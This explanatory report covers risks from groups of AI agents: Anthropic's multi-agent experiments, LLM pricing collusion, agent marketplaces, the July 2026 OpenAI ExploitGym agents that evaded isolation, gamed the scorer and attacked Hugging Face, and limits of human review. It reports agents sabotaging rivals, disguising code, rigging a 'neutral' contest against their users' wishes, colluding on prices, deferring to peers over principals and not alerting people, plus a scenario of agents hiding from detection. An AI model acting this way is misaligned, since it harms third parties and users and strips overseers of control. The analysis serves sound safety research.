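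Signing messages adds little delay once the system is running, but someone has to issue the keys, replace them and cancel those of retired agents. Signing is most useful between companies, where a forged message is a realistic threat, and less useful inside one company, where the harness already tracks which agent sent each message.

Any of these checks can also stop legitimate work. Elina's false alarms, described in the previous section, were concentrated in a few workflows. In the hospital simulation, 16 of the 22 stops could not be traced to a real defect. Early, justified stops saved money because the later agents never ran. Ma and colleagues' first check on the outage report blocked some well-supported conclusions, and a revised version let all 20 reports through.

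It is less clear how much useful work their other repairs prevent. The contract repair correctly sent all 20 test contracts to a person, but all 20 had serious faults, so the test can't show how many sound contracts the new check would hold up. For the repaired personnel, finance and security requests, the researchers counted an answer as useful if it contained at least one relevant keyword. A company adopting such a control should also test it on legitimate requests and count how many it stops.

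## What happens when agents with different goals share an environment

An agent can stay within all its permissions and spending limits and still spoil another agent's work, especially when the two serve different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

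### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents with the same goal can choose incompatible ways of reaching it, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They tested two models that had to move their cars aside for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on US rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Each model would have done well among drivers who followed its own rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

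Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate, and end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit. If each catches 10 tonnes a month, the fishing can go on forever. If each catches 20, the lake is empty within a month. By the third month every agent would have caught more by holding back, but an agent that holds back alone mostly leaves more for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite tests of 15 language models on problems like this, in which even the best models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

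Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017 onwards, and profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) points out that margins rose when both competitors had adopted the software, but not when only one had. No one has to plan this, because software that learns from results can discover that it earns more when it doesn't undercut its rival.

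Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. But they think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want.

### Forty-five agents looking for faults

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments produced all three kinds of failure and one clear success. Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents all had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

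The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the solo agents to focus on. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. Much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to look, which a developer could also give to solo agents.

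Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But an agent made the final decision on what counted as a flaw, so the totals depend on its judgement.

This job suited a group because an agent that missed a flaw didn't damage the others' work. Writing a program together is harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Groups of 80 running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

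All the games were bad, whichever model built them, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. The share of merged changes shows whether the agents' work fits together, but not whether the result is good.

### Deciding whom to believe

Agents also have to decide which messages to trust. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from contradictions, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

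A second test required the opposite skill. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

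Telling agents to be more sceptical would help them resist the liar, but they might also dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that people manage this trade-off with institutions such as reputation and peer review, which agents mostly lack. Both tests used artificial situations and only Anthropic's models, so they show a weakness but not how often it matters in ordinary work.

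### Copies that make the same choice

Two agents running the same model differ only in their context and the software around them. If those are alike too, the agents tend to make the same decisions. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When it asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

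Agents that tend to make the same choice can overload a shared resource. Suppose 30 agents each choose one of ten equally good servers. If they choose at random, each server gets about three. If 18 prefer the same server, it gets six times its share while others sit idle. Something similar happened when Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents started programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Limiting how often each agent could request a slot would probably have prevented this, whatever the agents preferred.

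In theory, similarity can also help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. When Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly, however, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

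Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But Hammond and colleagues note that only a few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents that seem unrelated may run on the same model.

### Three agents told to do incompatible jobs

In an experiment inspired by a real deployment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model contradictory instructions to rewrite one program, on the same server, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model tested.

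With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. Some disguised their own code. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

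Newer models were better at ending the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the matter. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. Some of the truces with Mythos models came only after an agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout, so the truce rate doesn't account for damage done before the agents agreed.

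In many of the peaceful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the problem and asked for a person to step in. This was the right result, because only the people who gave the instructions could decide which language they wanted. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the question themselves with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then handed over the program and gave up what their users had asked for, although the users had not agreed to the contest or how it was scored.

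Agreement between agents therefore doesn't prove that they have served their principals. A person who needed the Go version would find the program written in Rust, even if the server was tidy and came with a polite note.

The experiment made conflict unusually likely because every agent had enough access to shut the others out, and at most one could fully succeed. A company could avoid much of the trouble by letting only one agent at a time change the server and barring all of them from disabling accounts. Still, every model's first response was sabotage, and two departments could easily give their agents conflicting instructions by accident.

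### Raising prices without being told to

In markets, cooperation among sellers can be the problem, because customers benefit when sellers compete. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market where each bought goods at the same cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

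Lee studied the silent version more systematically in September 2026, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning set as low as possible. In each market, four firms set prices at the same time for 200 rounds and could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting, and ran 20 markets for each mix of models.

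Each product costs 1.00 to make. If every firm sets the best price for itself given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they act as a single monopoly, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by returning to competitive prices, it earns 0.12 less than before in every later round. After two of those rounds it is worse off overall, so a firm that expects a response has a reason to keep its price high even without an agreement.

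Lee measures collusion by comparing the firms' average profit $\bar{\pi}$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

A score of 0 means the firms earn only competitive profits, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. A market counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

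| Models running the four firms | Collusion score | Average price | Settled markets, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt customers and firms alike. The model's negative score therefore doesn't mean that its firms competed.

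Shared habits affected prices here too. Every Gemini firm opened with a price of 3.00 and every Claude firm with 2.50. In four of the all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, and the firms earned less than half what they would have by competing. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement.

Fish and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agents in a similar two-firm market also set prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claimed to be the first to study this experimentally in language models. The strength of the effect depended on apparently harmless details of wording. Lee's results show that the effect also occurs with newer models and more firms, but not with every model. Larger models with more time to reason might behave differently, and Lee doesn't expect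 the ranking of models to last.

### Does variety keep prices down?

A market with several kinds of pricing software might be less prone to collusion than one where every agent is a copy of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) supports this idea. Pairs of identical language-model agents colluded readily, but a language model paired with an older kind of program, which learns prices by trial and error, did not. The language model used its prices to signal cooperation, but the other program could not interpret the signals.

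Lee's results are less encouraging, because different language models could often coordinate. Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Markets with one firm using each model were significantly less collusive, but 3 of 20 still reached near-monopoly profits. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, the differences between most individual mixes and the uniform markets could have been due to chance.

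Mixed markets also make it harder to assign blame for high prices. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's firms kept prices up at an average of 1.85, while DeepSeek's charged 1.79 and earned more. A regulator looking for the firm that led prices upwards would therefore identify one that gained less from the increase than its competitor.

Telling agents not to collude may not work either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested rules for agents in markets where firms choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, an instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

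### Buying and selling through agents

In a market where agents act for both customers and businesses, customers can lose out even if the businesses never collude. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks their agents questions, compares offers and pays. This could benefit both sides, because an agent can ask about a combination of dishes or services that no website lists.

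Leading models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally. Results got much worse in larger markets. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. This gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality, so a business facing such customers would gain more from speeding up its agent than from improving its food. The businesses, mostly Mexican restaurants and building contractors, were invented, as were the customers, so these figures may not apply to other markets.

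Later studies found related weaknesses in newer models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favoured whichever item was listed first, though it concerns position and not how quickly a seller replied. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents traded services whose quality the buyer can't easily judge, as with a car repair. Sellers' agents often cheated over repeated dealings, and buyers' agents focused mostly on price and didn't punish the cheating enough to stop it.

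In *Toolflation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models of that year, acted as buyers of software tools in 20 markets. Each market had ten sellers, which could rewrite their tools' descriptions before each new round. *Toolflation* concludes that the sellers distorted these markets by tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers, without anyone suggesting it. All ten sellers in a market ran the same model, so shared habits may have strengthened the effect.

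### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

In many of these cases, no single action looks dangerous. A shop does nothing wrong by keeping its price steady, but harm results when four shops do so in response to one another. Similarly, Ma and colleagues' service agents each had permission to make their payments, but together the payments exceeded a shared cap.

Choosing a better model may not solve this. Four of the five office failures that Ma and colleagues studied occurred with all ten models, and no model was the safest across all five. A model that rarely exceeded the spending cap could still mishandle private records.

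Agents can cause problems together even when each one serves its user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. One such assistant would be a minor nuisance, but if hundreds of people had one, every restaurant would appear fully booked while many tables stood empty.

Reid and colleagues warn that when different companies own the agents, some failures are outside any single organisation's control. A shop, for example, can inspect its own pricing agent but not its competitor's, and it may lose money if it alone lowers its price.

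### Reasons to doubt the worst results

Researchers designed most of these experiments to provoke trouble. Few employers would knowingly tell three agents to rewrite one program in three languages. Real firms also face new competitors, changing costs and customer complaints. The studies show what agents can do under certain conditions, but they give little idea of how often those conditions arise.

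Simple changes also reduce some of the failures. The GPT-5.1 sellers cheated less when researchers gave them a concern for their customers' interests, though they didn't set better prices. Repairing the workflows eliminated most of the failures in Ma and colleagues' retests. The instruction against collusion probably failed because the agents still had a goal that rewarded high prices. If so, better instructions should help most with misunderstandings and least where an agent gains by ignoring the instructions.

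Newer models did better in several of Anthropic's tests, including those on lying scouts and unshared facts. But Anthropic doesn't expect smarter models to coordinate well automatically, since its most capable models could also lock out their rivals faster.

Making agents less cooperative would be a poor remedy, because users want agents that share discoveries, divide a job and find deals that suit both sides. The ability to predict another agent's response helps two firms keep prices high, but it also helps two agents stop sabotaging each other. Whether cooperation is bad depends on who is harmed, and the agents often have no information about the customers or users it harms.

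Evidence from outside the laboratory is still scarce. The German petrol stations used much simpler software than today's agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare large case of language-model agents cooperating on something nobody had asked them to do.

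## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Unlike the researchers in the experiments just described, who put agents together to see what would happen, OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and was trying to keep them apart.

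Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks found a channel they shared with other agents and used it as a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also got around OpenAI's isolation and tried to deceive the automated scorer.

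Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report.

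### From a first note to a break-in

The July message board was not the first. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym test with an improvised message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
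| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI's repairs erase the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the attack |
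| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, although other staff had come across one in both May and June.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied part of a private evaluation dataset to a place where anyone could open it. Most of the attack ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

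Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data. On 19 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a second internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain high-level access.

### How the investigators worked

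Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the gaps they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

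The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading. This was awkward because the same model had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. It also made mistakes that went uncorrected for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They warn that the model may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

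Missing data is a smaller worry, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable. Claims about why agents acted are less reliable, because they depend on one model's interpretation of other agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused an action.

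### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message was a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator.

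The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments across several projects that together involved hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

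The other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere, and the attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. The coordinator gave some orders for the attack while looking for a connection to the software in its own task, but apparently stopped when there wasn't one.

Excluding files and messages that the investigators could not classify, more than half of the messages shared information or ideas, and over a quarter asked questions or made requests. Only about 5% explicitly coordinated work, for example by claiming a task or objecting to a plan. The investigators classified messages using simple text patterns, so they probably missed some orders, but the board seems to have worked more like a technical forum than a chain of command.

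The agents still developed rules for sharing things. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an action. A file or project could have an "owner". In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

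No single agent designed these conventions. The first personal mailbox on the board, for example, never received a message. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and its neighbours began to use mailboxes too. More agents then copied them because the main message list had become too long to search.

The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, which nobody could realistically have sent in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its team's files despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking everyone else's queue and that it had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end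 of that day. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is plausible but untested, because nobody gave a single agent the same total budget.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The coordinator used long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Many of the volunteers had concluded that they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so by their own reasoning they had little to lose.

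One agent promised to take part and then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was lost anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead. A different volunteer tried something that might permanently crash its system, and it never reported back. The others then warned everyone against repeating the test.

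The agent that had invented one kind of experiment prepared its own version, but removed it minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues describe much of this behaviour as altruistic. Agents often shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents taking from the group without contributing. But the sacrifices are less striking than they first appear, because an agent that expects to fail gives up nothing by volunteering.

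### Who joined the attack and who refused

As the attack accelerated on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. All of them had already found the board, and most had probably been cheating or trying to, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack another company given the chance.

Many of the agents that joined recognised that this was not part of their task. The investigators examined a smaller set of transcripts for this question and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and that none concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

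Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity clearly unethical and declined, and another that recognised it as hacking and decided that it should not join. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out completely. Another agent limited its part because it worried about shutting down Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using the access it had. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

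The agents also restrained one another. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object. Another vetoed this because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. Neither report gives the number of refusals. Fewer than 10% of the 533 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

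No agent is known to have told a person about the problem. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. They decided that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few instead raised the problem on the message board, with the agents that were causing it.

### Why the agents did it

The evidence is strongest for the role of impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they had more time to look for alternatives after the intended method failed.

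But an impossible task was not enough by itself to bring an agent to the board. If OpenAI spread even 20,000 agents evenly over the benchmark, more than 4,000 of them had a task that no model had solved, yet only 1,200 agents were on the board.

The reward for passing helps explain why stuck agents cheated instead of giving up. OpenAI found that one agent had earned a high reward in training by copying a program it was supposed to recreate. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

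Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. They then concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer, and hundreds of them worked for days to get past that check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed.

This is the same kind of failure as a false claim that spreads through a team, and having more agents increased the effort spent on the wrong problem. It was also hard to correct. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so none could return to the board and report that a plain answer had passed.

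Agents also helped unfamiliar agents with different tasks, which a wish to pass does not explain. OpenAI points to the training for cooperation described in earlier sections. According to the technical report, the research model was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents carried the habit of cooperating over from authorised teamwork to tasks they were supposed to do alone, and that training then reinforced it.

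The research model had also trained while the earlier message board existed. The July agents may therefore have been repeating behaviour that training had rewarded, which would make their cooperation less spontaneous than it looked. Understanding AI reached a similar view in October, citing Noam Brown's remarks about such training, but Brown was describing OpenAI's models in general. Nobody outside the company has compared the research model with one trained without cooperation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

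Weak isolation allowed the agents to organise. All of them could reach the same internal service, which was meant for installing software and did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI's repairs erased the first board, but agents had a new one running about a day after the tests resumed. Closing one channel had not stopped them from using another when they found it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, as of security.

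The agents' instructions and surrounding software also mattered. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, a model could be less than a hundredth as likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with the software and standing instructions of an ordinary OpenAI product. This finding is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, and a test designed after the incident may favour the fix. The result still suggests that the same model can behave very differently in another setting.

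Deference to other agents probably kept some of them going. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm another company's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. Such cases seem to have been a minority. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in information about the scorer, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Deference also prevented harm when the veto stopped the email.

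OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, but the company's own timeline gives some reason to doubt that this combination is rare. An agent wrote the first note in May, while working on an unrelated task that was missing a file, and broken tasks are hard to avoid in large training runs. The unusual features in July may instead have been the number of agents and how long OpenAI let them run.

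### Was it one swarm?

The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and much of the public discussion has adopted their words. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which might be "better viewed as having one single mind". Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

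Critics object that "swarm" makes a fairly neutral technical development sound sinister or human. Understanding AI acknowledges the objection but keeps the word, because most of the agents were copies of one model working together. OpenAI also uses the word, but adds that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

The record fits a loose network of temporary teams better than a single mind. Agents overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause and disagreed about what was acceptable. Even the most prominent coordinator had little to do with the attack. Some of the agents' apparent unity may come from their similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. Hundreds of near-copies that read the same announcement on a message board could all decide to join an attack without sharing a mind or obeying a leader.

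The agents' quarrels are only partly reassuring, because the agents still broke into another company. Cotra's alarm doesn't depend on the agents having been united. She told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will look for any remaining holes. Speaking for herself rather than METR, she fears that a later group of agents could secretly establish itself inside an AI company, interfere with the systems meant to detect it, and recruit newer models as they arrive.

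Searches of the July agents' transcripts found frequent reasoning about automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. A model ran these searches and could have missed better-hidden cases. Cotra suspects that the agents could have hidden from people much more effectively if they had been as preoccupied with human investigators as they were with the scorer. The incident doesn't test this, because the agents expected software to judge them and may have had no reason to think about people at all.

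Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, is calmer. He told CBS News that new technologies have always brought danger, and he is confident that people can stay in control. But he too wants rules on who has access to such systems and how they use them. Cotra wants standards that apply to every developer.

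## Supervising a running system and assigning responsibility

People's ability to stay in control of a group of agents depends partly on how much of its work they can check. Suppose a company runs fifty agents, and each takes 40 actions an hour, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record. Together they take 2,000 actions an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to check each action can check 120 an hour, or 6% of them. Checking them all would take 17 people working without breaks.

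Software can screen the actions, but it will miss some. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, agents running continuously take 48 harmful actions a day. Screening that catches 80% of them still lets about ten through. Checking a random 6% of the actions that pass screening would find, on average, less than one of those ten.

Ten a day is also only an average. Because copies of one model share its flaws, the company might see no harmful actions for a week and then seventy in an afternoon.

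### Using limited attention

A reviewer achieves more by checking only what the software flags, as long as it doesn't flag too much. If the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, the reviewer gets about 100 false alarms and one or two real problems an hour. The reviewer can just check them all in that time, but only about one flag in 60 is a real problem. If the software wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions, the queue grows faster than one person can clear it.

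According to Reid and colleagues, review then breaks down because people come to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view, and repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before any harm reveals it. The researchers suggest capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they refuse. When the load exceeds the cap, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

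People can properly approve only a few costly, unusual or irreversible actions, so a company has to assume that some of the rest will be harmful and limit the damage each can do. If ten harmful actions a day get through and none can spend more than $50, the company loses at most $500 a day. With a $5,000 limit, it could lose $50,000 a day.

Making actions reversible also helps, although the company may have little time to reverse them. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives someone a chance to cancel one. But fifty agents take more than 300 other actions in those ten minutes, and some may depend on the email having been sent. Restoring a file from a backup is easy, but someone also has to find everything that agents based on the wrong version.

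Stopping rules let software act without waiting for a person. It can halt an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, or pause all the agents when hourly spending reaches twice its usual level. More than a third of the stops in Elina's trials were false alarms, so someone with authority to restart the work has to be available, or a harmless fluctuation could leave it halted overnight.

A staged release limits the damage while the company is still learning how often things go wrong. The company might start with two agents, which take 80 actions an hour, few enough for one reviewer to check them all. If the reviewer finds nothing harmful in 3,000 actions, which takes about 38 hours, the company can be roughly 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000. That estimate may not hold for fifty agents, because some failures appear only when more agents interact. Reid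 and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions in a closed test environment, and adding more only as confidence in the safeguards grows.

### What a record must contain

When safeguards fail to stop a harmful action, someone has to work out how it happened. Suppose an agent in the training-day example books a hall the manager never approved. The receipt shows only that the payment software accepted a request. The table applies Reid and colleagues' recommendations on logging and identity to this case.

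| What the investigator needs to know | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| Which agent paid | An identity for that one running copy, not just for the model or the role |
| Who told it to pay | The sender, recipient, time and exact text of every message and brief |
| On whose behalf it acted | The person behind this task, and the agent's accountable owner |
| Whether it had permission | The agent's limits and remaining budget at the moment of payment |
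| What information it used | The files, tool results and messages in its context at that step |
| How it understood the request | Any gaps it filled in, such as assuming that the manager had agreed |

Without the information in the first and third rows, an investigation can fail immediately. If several agents pay through one company login, investigators can't tell from the record which agent acted or for whom.

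Messages alone may not explain a failure. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name without pointing out that there was no list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A note on the file showing who created it and from what source would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

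### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

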